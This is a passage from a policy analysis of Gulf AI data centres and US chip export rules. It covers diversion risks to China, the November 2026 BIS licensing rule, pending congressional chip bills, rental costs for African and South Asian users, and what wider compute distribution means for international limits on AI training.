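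Both sides probably exaggerate the effect. By Soliman's figures, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts, while the world is trying to add 200 to 300 gigawatts in five years. The Gulf's share would be about 3 to 5 per cent. That would help a laboratory short of computing, but it would not decide the contest with China.

### How strong is the evidence of diversion?

There is little public evidence that chips have leaked through the UAE. KSL repeats one anonymous source's claim to Reuters that organised smuggling of AI chips to China ran through countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

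The evidence from Southeast Asia is stronger. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was an Nvidia customer, helped divert AI technology to China, which Megaspeed denies (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)). In November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, so it now needs the Commerce Department's approval to receive American exports and will probably not get it (Reuters' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

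Nvidia's Jensen Huang has acknowledged that some of the company's chips reached China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Because the admission was against his interest, it is good evidence that diversion happens, but it doesn't show how many chips were involved.

None of this implicates G42 or Humain. G42's defenders can also point out that American officials can monitor its clusters, and that chips would be hard to remove unnoticed from a large, closely watched site. But the lack of known cases is weaker evidence when enforcement is slow. Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported in June 2026 that Washington had not updated its blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap in over a decade. According to its sources, officials considered more than 100 firms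 security risks.

Remote use by Chinese companies differs from diversion because no chip has to move and, until November 2026, American rules generally allowed it. BIS evidently believes that some data centres were already supplying Chinese companies, because it gave such data centres time to apply for a licence. Remote use is also easier to stop than diversion, since an operator can end a customer's access in minutes, whereas a chip that has reached China stays there.

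### Model weights, surveillance and leverage

A company that runs its best model in the Gulf has to keep a copy of the model's weights (essentially its parameters) there. A thief who copies them has the model for good, whereas stolen chips soon lose their value. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export control on the weights of some advanced closed models. BIS removed that control in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes, so protecting weights now depends more on licence conditions and developers' own precautions.

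OpenAI, which is to help operate the first gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi, has more reason than anyone to protect its models. It can also keep its most valuable ones in the United States. Both points are good answers to the fear of theft, but the second weakens the claim that Gulf sites are as useful as American ones.

Supporters can fairly say that surveillance of a population takes far fewer chips than training a leading model, and that a government could buy the equipment from China. Refusing to export a gigawatt of chips would therefore do little to prevent surveillance. However, BIS can consider human rights when it reviews a licence application. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, no longer have to submit one, so the United States has given up a chance to ask what the chips are for.

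Critics also worry that the United States loses leverage once it has delivered the chips. The usual reply is that the buyer will need more. This is true of a state trying to keep up with the leaders, because its share of the world's computing power shrinks quickly without new chips. But a state that wants chips for a fixed task, such as surveillance, can manage for years with the ones it has, so American leverage is weakest over some of the uses that critics fear most.

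### What does the November 2026 rule require?

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies getting around limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, when two conditions hold:

- The company supplying the chips knows they are for a data centre that will provide computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.
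- That computing exceeds 12 million TPP, BIS's measure of chip performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, or fewer newer chips. It is roughly half the fallback capacity in the health service example and less than 1 per cent of a cluster for training a leading model. Training Grok 4 with that much computing power would take more than ten years, even at full speed. A data centre can therefore keep serving Chinese customers who want AI for ordinary business, but it needs a licence to help a Chinese laboratory train a leading model.

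Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips has the duty to check. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who ignores obvious signs can still be treated as having known. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought chips for local customers and then starts renting them to a Chinese company may need a licence, even if its present owner had no part in the original sale. American-made chips stay under the rule when a foreign company builds them into its own servers, however small their share of the finished product.

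The main task for G42 or Humain is to identify each customer's ultimate parent, add up the computing that goes to Chinese companies, and get a licence before the total passes the threshold. The total can include several sites if they share work and data as one system, so Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping the computing for Chinese customers separate. G42 already screens its customers and monitors their computing loads, so it may have little to change. A smaller operator that rents to resellers has a harder job because it may not know who the final user is.

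Data centres already over the threshold when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". BIS could deny an operator future chips without winning that argument in court, so an operator who wants more chips would be unwise to rely on having the better legal case.

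The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that global banks and private lenders increasingly want borrowers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to show an American export licence before drawing on a loan to buy chips. The requirement affects part of a $48 billion lending boom in Southeast Asia. Essaid (2026) suggests in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf companies an edge. That seems plausible for the UAE, where approved entities can import chips without a licence, but less so for Saudi Arabia, where buyers need one, as they do in Malaysia.

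### Which bills are before Congress?

Congress is close to passing three chip bills as part of the annual defence bill. They mainly target China, and most of their effects on the Gulf would be indirect.

| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | Little direct effect on approved buyers, but diversion through the Gulf would be more tempting and more serious |
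| Chip Security Act | Act against smuggling; the version introduced in 2025 would require a way to check where exported chips are | More monitoring of chips in Gulf data centres |
| MATCH Act | Restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment and press allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese factories | Fewer Chinese chips to fall back on, and so more American leverage |

The AI Overwatch Act would write into law a limit that BIS can now change at will. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington still allows into China case by case. Huang argues that China should be able to buy older American technology so that it stays dependent on it. Supporters of selling to the Gulf make much the same argument for those sales, although they want to keep China out.

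The MATCH Act's exception for allies would exclude foreign companies' existing factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK, from the new equipment controls, according to 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026).

The US House of Representatives' final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on 8 December, and The Business Times reports that it includes all three bills. The bills were not yet law on 9 December, when the House Rules Committee was due to consider the text before final votes in both chambers.

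The bills look likely to pass. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, signed off on 3 December. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that removed a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. This time, senators of both parties had just questioned Huang about whether he knowingly helped chips reach China. Techkoll reports concerns that the bills could still be delayed if leaders tie the defence bill to a temporary budget deal.

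Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that Congress has limited direct power over exports to the Gulf because the executive branch issues the licences. The administration used that freedom in July to ease the rules for the UAE while lawmakers were already weighing these bills, according to The Edge Singapore. The two policies are compatible if chips sold to the UAE stay there and Chinese companies cannot use them on a large scale, so the case for trusting the Gulf depends heavily on how well the monitoring works.

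### Who can rent computing in the Gulf, and at what price?

Under terms announced in 2025, American cloud companies and other approved providers will run the Abu Dhabi campus's computing. A company in Nairobi or Karachi would therefore rent from Microsoft, Oracle or perhaps G42, not from the Emirati state. It would be subject to the provider's terms, American export rules and, because the machines are in Abu Dhabi, Emirati law.

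For some customers, renting is the easiest legal way to use advanced chips. Pakistan, for example, is in the same missile-related country group as Saudi Arabia, so a Pakistani company needs an American licence to import advanced chips. The company can instead rent them in Abu Dhabi if the provider accepts it as a customer.

The November rule may shut out a few other countries, because its list of arms-embargoed countries includes several in Africa, among them Sudan, Libya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. A Congolese company that wanted a large amount of computing would need a licence, as a Chinese one would. The rule was written for China and is a clumsy way to decide what Congolese companies may rent, but the practical effect is probably small because few of them need the equivalent of 760 H200s.

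The cost of access depends on what the customer uses it for. To cover its costs, the operator of the Abu Dhabi campus would have to charge about $2.10 an hour for each chip if customers used it all the time. If the chip produced 500 tokens a second, that would be about $1.20 per million tokens. Serving the nurse in the earlier example, who made 40 requests a day, would cost about 2 cents a day, or 5 cents if the chips were used only half the time. At 2 cents each, a health service with half a million daily users would pay roughly $4 million a year. Even a fairly poor country could afford that, although the staff would also need computers, electricity and a reliable connection, which may cost much more.

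Training a leading model is far beyond most countries' budgets. At the same hourly price, renting 100,000 chips for a year would cost about $1.8 billion. More computing in the Gulf would improve these countries' access to AI, but it would not make many of them developers.

### Do African and South Asian users gain a supplier or a new dependence?

Other countries gain capacity from these data centres, but probably not much independence. An American cloud company that opens a site in Abu Dhabi is still the same supplier, and distance makes little difference to most AI services. G42's own share of the chips would help more, because it would give customers another company to bargain with. But G42 also uses American chips, and may soon be an American company.

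A customer that rents from G42 also depends on two foreign governments, since either the US or the UAE could interrupt the service. Some African states have reason to be wary of the UAE. Sudan broke off relations with it in 2025, accusing it of arming a rebel force, which the UAE denies. Sudan's government is therefore unlikely to want its records stored in Abu Dhabi.

How much this matters depends on how easily a customer can leave. A customer that sends text to an open-weight model can switch providers in a day or so, because others can run the same model, but one that has moved its records and software to a single provider may need months. African and South Asian governments could therefore use cheap Gulf computing quite safely if they kept copies of their data elsewhere and tested a second supplier. The same precautions would have helped the Amazon customers who lost data in Bahrain.

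Some countries are trying to avoid choosing between American and Chinese suppliers. Techkoll reported on 9 December that Malaysia is building two separate sovereign AI systems with American and Chinese technology. This costs more than building one, but it gives Malaysia a backup if either country cuts it off. Supporters of exports wanted to avoid this result. The report came three weeks after Washington began to require licences for Malaysian buyers.

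### Would more computing in more countries make joint limits harder?

Governments worried about the dangers of advanced AI might one day agree on joint limits, such as a maximum size for training runs. They would have to know where the large clusters are and what they are used for. Export conditions could help if they held data centres in many countries to the same security and reporting standards.

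The Biden administration planned to set security conditions openly. BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* lists the requirements for large foreign operators under the AI Diffusion Rule, including a strict American government standard for cloud security and checks on ownership, supply chains and staff. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed observed that companies would in effect volunteer for American jurisdiction in exchange for the chips. The Trump administration dropped that rule and has not published the security conditions it set for G42 and Humain. Without the text, other countries cannot adopt those conditions and China has no reason to trust them.

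US partners may still share some of the monitoring. The State Department has suggested extending G42's system to other members of Pax Silica, and Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes closer cooperation between Israel, the UAE, Qatar and the United States. But that cooperation is meant to reduce China's advantage, and the United States would most need China's agreement for any joint limit.

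For now, a deal between the United States and China would cover most of the world's computing, since more than four-fifths of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to them. If the Gulf took another 5 or 10 per cent, a limit could still work without the Gulf states signing, as long as American companies ran most of the chips, because Washington could bind those companies by law. But G42's own share is a fifth of 500,000 chips a year, or 100,000, which is enough for a cluster that could train a leading model. If G42 controlled those chips and found the researchers to use them, the UAE would need to be part of any agreement.

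The war has made inspection harder too. A single campus with a known power supply is fairly easy to watch, but the UAE is now considering several sites, some of them underground or inside mountains, which would protect the chips from drones but hide them from inspectors. Location checks like those in the Chip Security Act could help, but only if both sides trusted the readings, and China is unlikely to trust a system that the United States controls.

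Every new owner of a large data centre also has a reason to oppose limits on its use, because idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones. An American company would object as strongly as a Gulf fund. A limit on only the largest training runs would be easier to accept, because the owner could still rent out the chips for inference.
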